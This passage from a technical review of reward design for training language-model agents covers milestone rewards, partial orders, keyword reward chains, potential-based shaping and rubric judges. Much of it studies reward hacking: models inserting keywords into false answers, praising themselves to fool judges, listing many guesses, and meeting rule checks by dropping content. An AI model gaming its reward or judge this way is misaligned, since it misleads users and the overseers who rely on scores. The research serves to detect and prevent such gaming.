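A pointer is also much stricter than an LCS. Suppose a list has five milestones and the agent finds a shortcut that skips only the second. The LCS score is 4/5, but the pointer stays at the second milestone, so the agent gets credit only for the first. To address this, Zheng and colleagues have the language model revise the list when a new successful attempt takes a better route. For the 7B model, the revised lists did only slightly better than fixed lists written by people, averaging 52.6% against 52.2% over two benchmarks.

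Milestones can also help when the reward does not check their order. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write subgoals for tasks on websites. They measure progress as the share of subgoals completed, in any order. A separate network learns to predict this progress, P, from the agent's actions so far and the current page. The reward at step t becomes

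r'_t = r_t + α[P(s_(t+1)) − P(s_t)],

where r_t is the ordinary reward for success, s_t is the situation at step t, and α sets the strength of the extra reward. The agent therefore earns something whenever its predicted progress rises. A model with 12 billion weights reached 43.0% on 165 website tasks with this reward and about 35% without it.

Order may still have an indirect effect here. Wang and colleagues observe that successful attempts at the same task tend to share a stable longest common subsequence of actions, such as opening a menu, finding a repository and clicking "clone". Since the network processes the actions in sequence, it can learn this pattern even if no rule requires that order.

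They also checked how well the subgoals matched success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But only 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal, partly because the agent sometimes found a valid way to succeed without one. A reward that required every subgoal would have rejected the other 40% of successful attempts. The share of subgoals completed was a better guide. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had the higher share about 84% of the time.

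*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines eight attempts at the same task into a map of situations and the moves between them, instead of using a list. Situations that successful attempts passed through become possible milestones, and situations that appear repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, become possible traps. The agent earns credit for moves towards milestones and loses credit for moves towards traps. If two successful attempts did things in different orders, the map contains both routes.

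This method succeeded 94.6% of the time on unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation. GraphGPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of map but rewards only closeness to the goal, reached 91.5%. When Qian and colleagues gave all milestones equal weight, the rate fell to 89.7%. The improvement came from giving more weight to milestones that reliably led to success, and from comparing each move with the alternatives in the same situation. On a shopping benchmark, the method scored 78.6%, compared with 74.8% for their own rerun of GraphGPO. The original GraphGPO paper reports 78.7%, so that gain is less certain.

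These experiments are good evidence for using milestones but weak evidence for checking their order. A website already enforces much of the order, since an agent cannot click a button on a page it has not opened. A written answer has no such constraint, so a model can recommend a drug before considering the illness. An explicit check of the order could therefore matter more for text, but reliably detecting a diagnosis in a paragraph is also harder than detecting that an agent has opened a page.

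### When several orders are right

A fixed sequence can easily require more than the task does. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a game in which an agent has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. If the reward machine requires wood, then iron, then the factory, the agent has to get the wood first even if the iron is closer.

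A partial order specifies only the pairs of steps whose order matters. For the iron bridge, the agent must have both the wood and the iron before using the factory, but it can collect them in either order. This allows two sequences, and the rope bridge allows two more.

Varricchione and colleagues build a machine that accepts every partial-order plan for a goal. They prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because the larger machine accepts everything the smaller one does. Their agents also earned more in practice on three tasks from the game. They cite an earlier study by Illanes and colleagues in which machines built from a partial-order plan beat machines built from a fixed sequence.

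Allowing the steps in any order makes the machine larger. For ten steps, a machine with a fixed order needs ten states before the end, one for each step. A machine that allows any order needs 1,023, because it has to track which steps are done. The theorem is about the best possible policy, so it does not guarantee that an agent will find a good policy faster.

A partial order could fix a fault in LCS scoring of written answers. Suppose a user asks how a doctor should treat an infection, and the reference lists four steps: examine the patient, check for allergies, diagnose, and prescribe. The only ordering requirements are that the examination come before the diagnosis, and that both the diagnosis and the allergy check come before the prescription.

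| Order of the steps in the rollout | LCS score | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Examine, check allergies, diagnose, prescribe | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Check allergies, examine, diagnose, prescribe | 0.75 | 3 of 3 |
| Examine, check allergies, prescribe, diagnose | 0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| Prescribe, examine, check allergies, diagnose | 0.75 | 1 of 3 |

The LCS gives the last three answers the same score, although the second is perfectly good and the fourth recommends a drug before examining the patient. Each has one step out of place compared with the reference, and the LCS does not measure whether that matters. A score based on the constraints would be different for each. It would have to count a missing step as breaking the constraints that involve it, because otherwise an empty answer would break none.

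RLVRR takes the best match among several references, which is a rough substitute for a partial order. This example has only three valid orders, so three references could cover them all if each used a different one. But if five steps can come in any order before a conclusion, there are 120 valid orders.

The designer also has to find out which pairs of links must come in a particular order. In the bridge game, the software derives the order from rules that specify what each action requires. Open-ended questions have no such rules. One could compare the references and require an order only where they all agree, but if the order of two links is random, three references will still agree 25% of the time, and ten will agree 0.2% of the time. At the prices that Jiang and colleagues report, writing seven more references for each of 10,000 prompts would cost about $29. If one model writes them all,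 though, it may use the same order every time out of habit, which would make an optional order look necessary. Asking the model which steps depend on which others would avoid this problem, but someone would have to check its answers.

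## How can a reward chain itself be gamed?

The invented chain used earlier gives full marks for content to this false answer: "No, Facebook denied it would become Meta Platforms in October 2021." It scores 3/3 because the keywords *Facebook*, *Meta Platforms* and *October 2021* each appear once and in the right order. The style checks ignore facts, so they can't correct this. If a true answer in the same group has the same keywords and style, GRPO gives both answers the same advantage.

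An answer can also game the chain without denying anything. "Facebook became Alphabet, Horizon or Meta Platforms in October 2021" scores 3/3 because the text search checks only for the chain's keywords, so the two wrong guesses don't lower the score. "Facebook became Meta Platforms in October 2021 because a court ordered it to" also scores 3/3, although the reason is false.

Models do write answers like these. Jiang and colleagues print four trained models' answers to the question of whether Facebook changed its name. The model trained with a learned reward model said no, and wrote that the October 2021 announcement about Meta "did not materialize". The BLEU-trained model also said no, while the RLVRR-trained model answered correctly. The invented chain would give the "did not materialize" answer a low score, but only because the score penalises repetition and the answer names Facebook at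 least nine times, so a one-sentence version of the same denial could score well.

Keywords work as a reward because they usually appear in true statements. A model that writes "Meta Platforms" and "October 2021" is normally describing Facebook's change of name. But during training the model may learn an easier way to produce the keywords, and they would then no longer indicate a good answer.

### Overlap scores and human readers

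Something similar happened with older rewards based on shared words. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarise news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. Like the chain's content score, ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, but computes it over all the words. People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them.

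| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference summaries | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One of the articles was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start a race in Bahrain. The ROUGE-trained model's summary ended in the fragments "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It also said that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, but in the article, Lewis Hamilton did. The false statement helped the score because its words matched the reference summary. This summary shared more words with the reference than the imitation-trained model's summary did.

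The remedy was to keep imitating reference summaries while training with the reward. This preserved only about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L, but readers rated the resulting summaries higher than those from imitation alone or the reward alone. RLVRR's penalty for drifting from the original model may protect fluency in a similar way.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) found a milder mismatch. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an English-to-French system from 40.35 to 41.16, but it "barely improves the human impression of the translation quality". The paper notes that BLEU may not match what people value, but also that the gain was small and people compared only 500 examples. This is weaker evidence than the results on summaries, where the harm was large.

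Other researchers used rewards meant to measure meaning. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added a reward for entailment, whether one text follows logically from another. People preferred its summaries to an earlier system's for both relevance and readability, though the model was also rewarded for including important words. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that a learned measure of quality also made summaries more relevant to human readers.

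In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training with a reward from BLEURT, a learned metric, lowered the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 30.21 to 28.94. But human raters found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning, with no significant improvement in fluency.

Comparing the answer's meaning with the reference could catch the false answer about Facebook, since the two contradict each other. But a neural network would have to make the comparison, and the model being trained can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

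### Credit that a better judge would refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happens with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models graded the answers to 300 test prompts by the same criteria.

Their exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

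exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N.

The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10 and the panel rejects 4 of that weight, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
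|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% does not mean that two thirds of the total reward was undeserved. It can also rise when honest progress slows, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. HealthBench scores are separate evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Exploitation under the weak judge grew about as much in models with 14 and 32 billion weights, so the problem is not limited to small models.

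Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related idea or a mere mention of the topic.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both. A stronger judge therefore reduces all three without eliminating any.

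A keyword chain would have a different mix of errors. A text search can't find a keyword that the answer only implies. An answer with two of three keywords also gets at most two thirds of the credit, so partial answers are less of a problem. But loose matching is much worse, because any statement containing "Meta Platforms" counts, regardless of its meaning.

### A list of things to include

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the trained model and the original one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

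| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their total weight to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

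Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to test the cause.

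Every item in RLVRR's content score checks whether something is present in the answer. The length checks and the penalty for repeated keywords would probably stop answers from nearly tripling in length, which should limit the errors that come with longer answers. But no part of the reward penalizes false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria, which penalise specific faults, but they did not test this. For a keyword chain, a designer could subtract points for phrases such as "did not change its name". This would catch only the wordings the designer thought of, and an answer can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. A rubric can include a general criterion such as "contains no false medical claims", but this works only if the judge can identify such claims.

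A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. The same is true of RLVRR. If one of six key points is "call an ambulance", leaving it out lowers the total reward by 0.083, while failing a length check with a weight of 0.3 lowers it by 0.15. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, which brings back a small pass-or-fail reward inside the longer list.

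*RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *MetaRubric* also bases credit partly on whether the answer supports what it says, so mentioning a point without support should earn less.

### Adding more guesses

A model can also exploit a presence reward by naming many possible answers. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video and name the emotions the person shows. The score ignored synonyms, so extra words carried little penalty, and each one raised the chance of a match. The model learned to write long lists of emotions.

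Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty for lists longer than the correct one. They tried three versions of the penalty, 1/(m − n + 1), n/m and log n / log m, where n is the number of words in the correct list and m is the number in the model's list. If the correct list has two words and the model's has eight, the reward is multiplied by 0.14, 0.25 or 0.33, respectively.

| Penalty for long lists | Score | Lists too long? |
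|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | yes |
| log n / log m | 68.05 | no |
| n/m | 67.79 | no |
| 1/(m − n + 1) | 67.60 | no |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered scores by less than a point. But the reward deteriorated during training with the strictest penalty, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two.

RLVRR already has a penalty similar to n/m, because it divides by the length of the longer keyword list, but it counts only words that belong to the chain. An emotion model that guessed "sad, angry, afraid" would lose reward for every wrong word, while the answer that lists "Alphabet, Horizon or Meta Platforms" loses none unless it becomes too long for the style check. To close this gap, the scorer would have to identify other company names as rival answers.

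Penalties for surplus items can also fail later in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was trained to criticise answers and rewarded for making the same points as human critics. When the reward measured only the share of human points covered, the model wrote too many critiques, so the researchers switched to a score that also penalised surplus points. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and this reward rose while the reward for its final verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the model comparing these critiques with the human ones to check for repetition first.

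### Changing the target or stopping early

A fixed list of criteria gives training the same target at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They scored all rollouts for a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so GRPO could still compare them.

Without dropout, which drops half the criteria, the largest science model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell by more than 21 points by step 600. Dropout slowed the fall. Over the last 200 steps, the average score was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. In medicine, the averages were 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it.

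Dropout hardly changed the peaks, so stopping the ordinary science run near step 200 would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues found the peak with a judge that cost 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes fewer resources to compute. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. A small difference means the model already writes much as it would with the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

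A designer could easily drop random links from a keyword chain, but this would not catch the false answer about Facebook. That answer contains every keyword in order, so it would get full marks whichever links remained.

The original RLVRR runs were probably too short to show such a decline. If their batch size of 128 means 128 prompts, the single pass through the prompts took only about 80 steps. The rubric runs were still improving at about 80 steps, although step counts are not directly comparable because batch sizes and learning rates differ between studies.

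### Which shortcuts does training find?

With an ordinary judge, researchers cannot easily tell which flaw a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built known flaws into the scoring in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer by its rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers could then see when the total score kept rising but the rubric score did not.

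Eight runs tested four features on two tasks with a model of 4 billion weights, and hacking appeared in six of them. The odds ratio in the table compares good and poor answers from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
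| Instructions | a set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the feature correlated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, so it becomes common before the model starts to exploit it. This explanation makes sense, but six runs are too few to establish a rule.

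The bonus for particular words is the closest of these to a keyword link. A designer chooses keywords because they appear in a good answer, so their odds ratio should usually be above 1. That makes them useful early in training, but a model may also quickly learn to insert them. The word bonus did moderate damage. After medical training, the model scored 44.4 on HealthBench with it, compared with 47.4 without any bonus. Self-praise was worse, at 36.1, below the model's score of 42.8 before training.

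Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log and looks for changes in the answers. It had no access to the separate rubric scores, but it detected hacking in all six runs and placed the start within or close to the expected range each time. The agent only detects hacking, so someone still has to repair the reward.

Self-praise also arises without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a model with science rubrics after it had learned to imitate a teacher's answers. By step 600, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer's correctness or structure. When the same judge regraded these answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

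Training a second model first on a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers, instead of having it copy the teacher's answers, largely prevented this. Only 1.7% of the second model's answers contained such phrases, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

A keyword chain avoids this failure because it doesn't use a judge. The sentence "This answer covers every required point" earns no content reward unless it happens to contain a keyword.

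### Following the rules and ignoring the question

A model can still hack its reward when no judge is involved. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that come entirely from small programs in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Each prompt combines a request with rules that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. Judges rated this answer 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the rule.

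Yoon and colleagues then trained models with these programs as the reward. The table gives averages over five small models. Another model rated the quality of the answers.

| Training | Rules followed | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Rule checks only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Rule checks and a likelihood test | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The decline was worst for rules about individual words, which were hardest for the models to follow. Answers to those prompts became much shorter, so the models seem to have met the rules by leaving out most of the content.

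The remedy in the last row, called CALIF, uses a frozen copy of the original model to test whether an answer suits the request. The software computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token that this copy gives the answer when it sees the request without the rules. It also computes this number for two answers that the original model wrote before training. The lower limit ℓ₀ comes from an answer written with the rules in view, and the upper limit ℓ₁ from one written without them. If v is the share of rules that the new answer follows, its reward is normally

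- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- v + 0.1, if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above 0;
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

The upper limit matters because a model can game the likelihood test too. When Yoon and colleagues gave a larger bonus for a higher likelihood, with no upper limit, a small model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Strengthening the usual penalty for drift instead of adding a limit could restore the original quality, but the share of rules followed then rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

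RLVRR's style checks are programs of the same kind, but its content score offers some protection. An answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would contain few of the keywords and so lose most of the content reward. A likelihood test could also help protect against answers that put the keywords in broken or irrelevant sentences.

Checking whether the base model gives an answer a low probability would be much less reliable against false answers. Two of the four models that Jiang and colleagues trained from the same base model wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its name, so the base model may not have given that answer a low probability. Comparing the answer's meaning with the reference could catch the error, but that would bring back a judge that training can exploit.

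## Which choices in designing a reward chain are still unsettled?

RLVRR fixes the links of each chain before training, averages their scores, and gives each finished rollout one number. A designer could change any of these, but no published experiment appears to compare the alternatives on the same reward chain. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other tasks, such as moving objects with a robot arm, using a command line and writing biographies.

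### When should a rollout earn the reward for a link?

The software could give the reward for a link at the token that completes it, rather than at the end of the answer. Filler after the last keyword would then earn nothing. But rewards given before the end can change which answer earns the most. If a keyword earned a fixed bonus every time it appeared, repeating one keyword could earn more reward than including all of them.

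Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every situation, for example to show how much of the task is done. When the situation changes from s to s′, the learner receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is 1 if late rewards count as much as early ones, and smaller if they count for less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for a rollout that passes through the situations s_0, s_1, …, s_n add up to

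(Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + … + (Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_(n−1))) = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0),

because everything in between cancels. All rollouts for a prompt start from the same s_0, and the designer sets the potential of a finished answer to 0. Every rollout then gets the same extra total, −Φ(s_0), so the best policy stays the best. With a smaller γ, the discounted total cancels in the same way.

The invented chain about Facebook's name change has three keywords: *Facebook*, *Meta Platforms* and *October 2021*. Suppose the potential is the content score that the text so far would get, and the rollout mentions Facebook twice.

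| The rollout has just written | Potential | Extra reward F | Fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook* | 0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| *Meta Platforms* | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| *Facebook* again | 0.67 | 0 | +0.33 |
| *October 2021* | 0.75 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| the end of the answer | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | +1.33 |

At the end, the rollout also earns its ordinary score of 0.75, which cancels the −0.75, so the model in effect receives the same 0.75 in instalments. The fixed bonuses add up to 1.33, compared with 1.00 for an answer without the repetition, so they would train the model to repeat itself. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the task, any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward.

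The table also shows that instalments can penalise the wrong part of a rollout. Repeating *Facebook* lowers the rollout's score by a quarter, but the loss only appears at the date, when the rollout's keyword list becomes longer than the reference's. The date therefore earns 0.08 instead of 0.33.

Splitting the reward into instalments doesn't make a flawed chain safe either. The false answer "No, Facebook denied it would become Meta Platforms in October 2021" would still get full marks for content. Instalments would help if the designer had a better final reward, such as a trusted judge's verdict, and used the chain only as the potential. The false answer would then gain 1 along the way, lose it at the end, and be left with the judge's 0.

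The change in timing would have no effect under standard GRPO, which gives every token the rollout's total reward. For timing to matter, the training method would have to credit each token only with the rewards that come after it, or use a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Yang and colleagues trained their command-line agent with a critic, so each token's advantage was the final score minus the critic's prediction at that point. On a separate set of 89 tasks, this agent solved 56.2% after 10 training steps and 64.0% after 110. With GRPO on the same training tasks and reward, the agent solved 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps.

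This is some evidence that credit for individual tokens helps even when the reward comes late. But the test doesn't isolate that effect, because GRPO needs several attempts at each task and so covered fewer tasks per step. The critic also took a lot of compute, since it was as large as the agent, which has 122 billion weights. In an earlier run that started with an untrained critic, the critic's predictions added noise for about half of the recorded steps.

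Another method finds the useful intermediate steps without a list of links. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare a robot's past successes with its past failures. For each step of the task, let w⁺(s, a) be the share of successful attempts that were in situation s and took action a, and w⁻(s, a) the same share for failed attempts. The reward is

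r = r_out(s) + λ · clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a))),

where r_out is 1 on success and otherwise 0, λ sets the strength of the extra reward, and the clip keeps the logarithm within fixed limits. If 60% of successful attempts but only 20% of failed ones reached for the bowl at this point, the logarithm is log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the robot earns extra for doing so. In practice, a classifier trained to tell successful attempts from failed ones estimates the ratio.

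Tsao and colleagues prove that this extra reward preserves the best policy if an action in a given situation always has the same result, even though the reward is not a difference of potentials. In that case, an action that led to success once can do so again. In simulation, a robot model with 3.3 billion weights reached 90% success in about half the steps it needed with the success reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method exceeded 80% success on three tasks, two of which the arm did not learn at all with the success reward alone.

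Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work. Text generation meets the condition of their theorem, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. But two rollouts rarely share more than their first few words, so the classifier would have to recognise similar passages in different wording. It would also need examples of success, which open-ended tasks don't provide. A designer could treat the rollouts with the highest chain scores as successes, but the classifier would then also learn to reward any tricks that raised those scores.

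One could test whether timing matters for a reward chain by training a model in two separate runs with the same chains, giving the content score at the end in one and in instalments in the other. Both runs would credit each token only with later rewards. Each rollout's total reward would be the same either way, so any difference in results would come from the timing. A third run with fixed bonuses would show how much harm the wrong kind of early reward does. People or independent judge models should also check the sentences around the keywords.

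### How should the links be combined?

Suppose a chain has five links, and one of them requires the main fact to be right. An answer that meets the other four but gets the fact wrong has a mean score of 0.8. Scoring by the lowest link gives it 0. A gate, which gives the mean if the essential link holds and 0 if it doesn't, also gives it 0. The table shows the rewards for this answer and three others, with their GRPO advantages as a group of four in parentheses.

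| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five links | 1.0 (+1.15) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.0 (+1.17) |
| Gets the fact wrong, meets the other four | 0.8 (+0.23) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.43) |
| Gets the fact right, misses one other link | 0.8 (+0.23) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.8 (+0.65) |
| Gets the fact right, misses three other links | 0.4 (−1.61) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.4 (−0.39) |

With the mean, training makes the false answer more likely, by exactly as much as a true answer that lacks something minor. The minimum discourages the false answer but treats every incomplete answer the same way. When links are either present or absent, the minimum is a pass-or-fail reward for the whole chain, which is wasteful when complete answers are rare. The minimum is more useful when links have graded scores. An answer that scores 0.9 on four links and 0.2 on the fifth gets 0.2, and the model can raise this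 only by improving the weakest link. Cheng and colleagues relied on graded scores of this kind when they used the minimum for reasoning steps.

The gate gives the most sensible ranking here, but it depends heavily on one check. A keyword search can't distinguish a fact from its denial, so the essential link would need a judge model or a specially written program. If that checker wrongly rejects a true answer, the answer scores zero, whereas with the mean it would lose a fifth of the marks. A gate can also bring back the problem of rare passes. If the model gets the fact right in only 1% of rollouts, about 92% of groups of eight will contain only zeros.

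Yang and colleagues chose something close to the mean for their command-line agent. They divide the number of checks passed by 20, however many checks the task has. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1. Dividing by each task's own number of checks would give 0.5 for both, although the hard task probably took much more work. But the median task has only four checks, so solving it completely earns 0.2, less than passing half the checks on a task with 20.

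In a chain trained with GRPO, dividing the reward by a fixed number has the same effect as dividing it by the number of links, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. The choice mattered for Yang and colleagues because they sampled one attempt per task and used a critic across all tasks.

Yang and colleagues' count gives no bonus for finishing, so the last check is worth 1/20 like every other, though a program that fails one essential check may be useless. An earlier version used a softer kind of gate, giving 1 for a complete solution and at most 0.4 for a partial one. They kept it for comparison but report no matched result. In the main run, the average reward levelled off at around 0.35 after 50 steps, while the share of test tasks that the agent solved completely rose from about 56% to 64%. The average count was therefore a poor guide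 to complete solutions, although in this case the error was harmless because it understated the improvement.

The agent did much better when rewarded by the count of passed checks than in an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, where its score rose from 43.8% to 47.2%. But the two runs also used different tasks and starting models, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of the reward. In experiments with a smaller model, they also saw the agent game the count by continually prolonging its attempts to pass more checks. In the main run, the average number of turns doubled from about 10 and then levelled off. Their main defence against gaming was to remove tasks with weak checks or known shortcuts before training.

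Researchers could compare the mean, the minimum and the gate directly by marking one factual link per prompt as essential and training the same model separately with each method. The same judge should score the essential link in every run. The result probably depends on how often the model gets the fact right before training, so the prompts should include both easy and hard facts. Graders should count false claims and missing points separately, because a gate could reduce false claims while increasing missing points.

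### Should the links stay the same during training?

A fixed chain gives the model a target that it can gradually learn to exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained each model on only one criterion for good fiction, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

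Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. At step 350, for example, four criteria are active, with weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares the rollouts in pairs instead of scoring them. A rollout that beats five of the seven others on a criterion earns 5/7. The rollouts' average reward is always 1/2, so it can't level off near the maximum as ordinary scores can.

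The table separates the effect of adding criteria from the effect of comparing in pairs. The fiction column shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version, and the last column shows how much its HealthBench score improved.

| Criteria | Judging | Fiction | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the start | scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| All from the start | pairs | 69.6% | not reported |
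| Added one by one | scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Added one by one | pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% |

In fiction, nearly all of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding criteria one by one contributed about four points, which could be chance, since each percentage is based on 40 pairs of stories that the judge compared seven times each. Three random orders of the criteria gave results between 73.9% and 81.0%, so either the order matters less than expected or the measurements are noisy. On HealthBench, by contrast, the gain came from introducing criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists all side effects, are easy enough to judge that comparisons add little.

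Three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the method as a whole works, but the annotators did not compare these stories with those of a model trained on a fixed rubric.

The medical result is more relevant to reward chains because their links are also easy to check. A designer could start with the most important key points and add the others in stages, with almost no extra work. Comparing rollouts in pairs would take much more work, because eight rollouts form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

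Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, choose a new check for every answer. A second language model, also called a critic, reads the answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a doubtful date in a biography. An external validator then checks that point. If the point is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is correct, the rewards are reversed. Both models train together, so the critic learns to find the writer's current weaknesses.

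This is a cheap way to score by the minimum. An answer that meets every possible criterion also survives the worst one, so a perfect critic would have to check only that one. Wu and colleagues write the goal as

max over writers, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)],

where R is 1 if answer a to prompt s meets the criterion c that the critic picked, and otherwise 0.

In the main test, the writer produced eight-sentence biographies and the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim in every answer reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A learned reward model reached only 72.3%.

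In an experiment with a smaller model, Wu and colleagues also kept the critic fixed while the writer trained. The share of correct claims was slightly higher with the fixed critic, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%, partly because the writer said less.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 |
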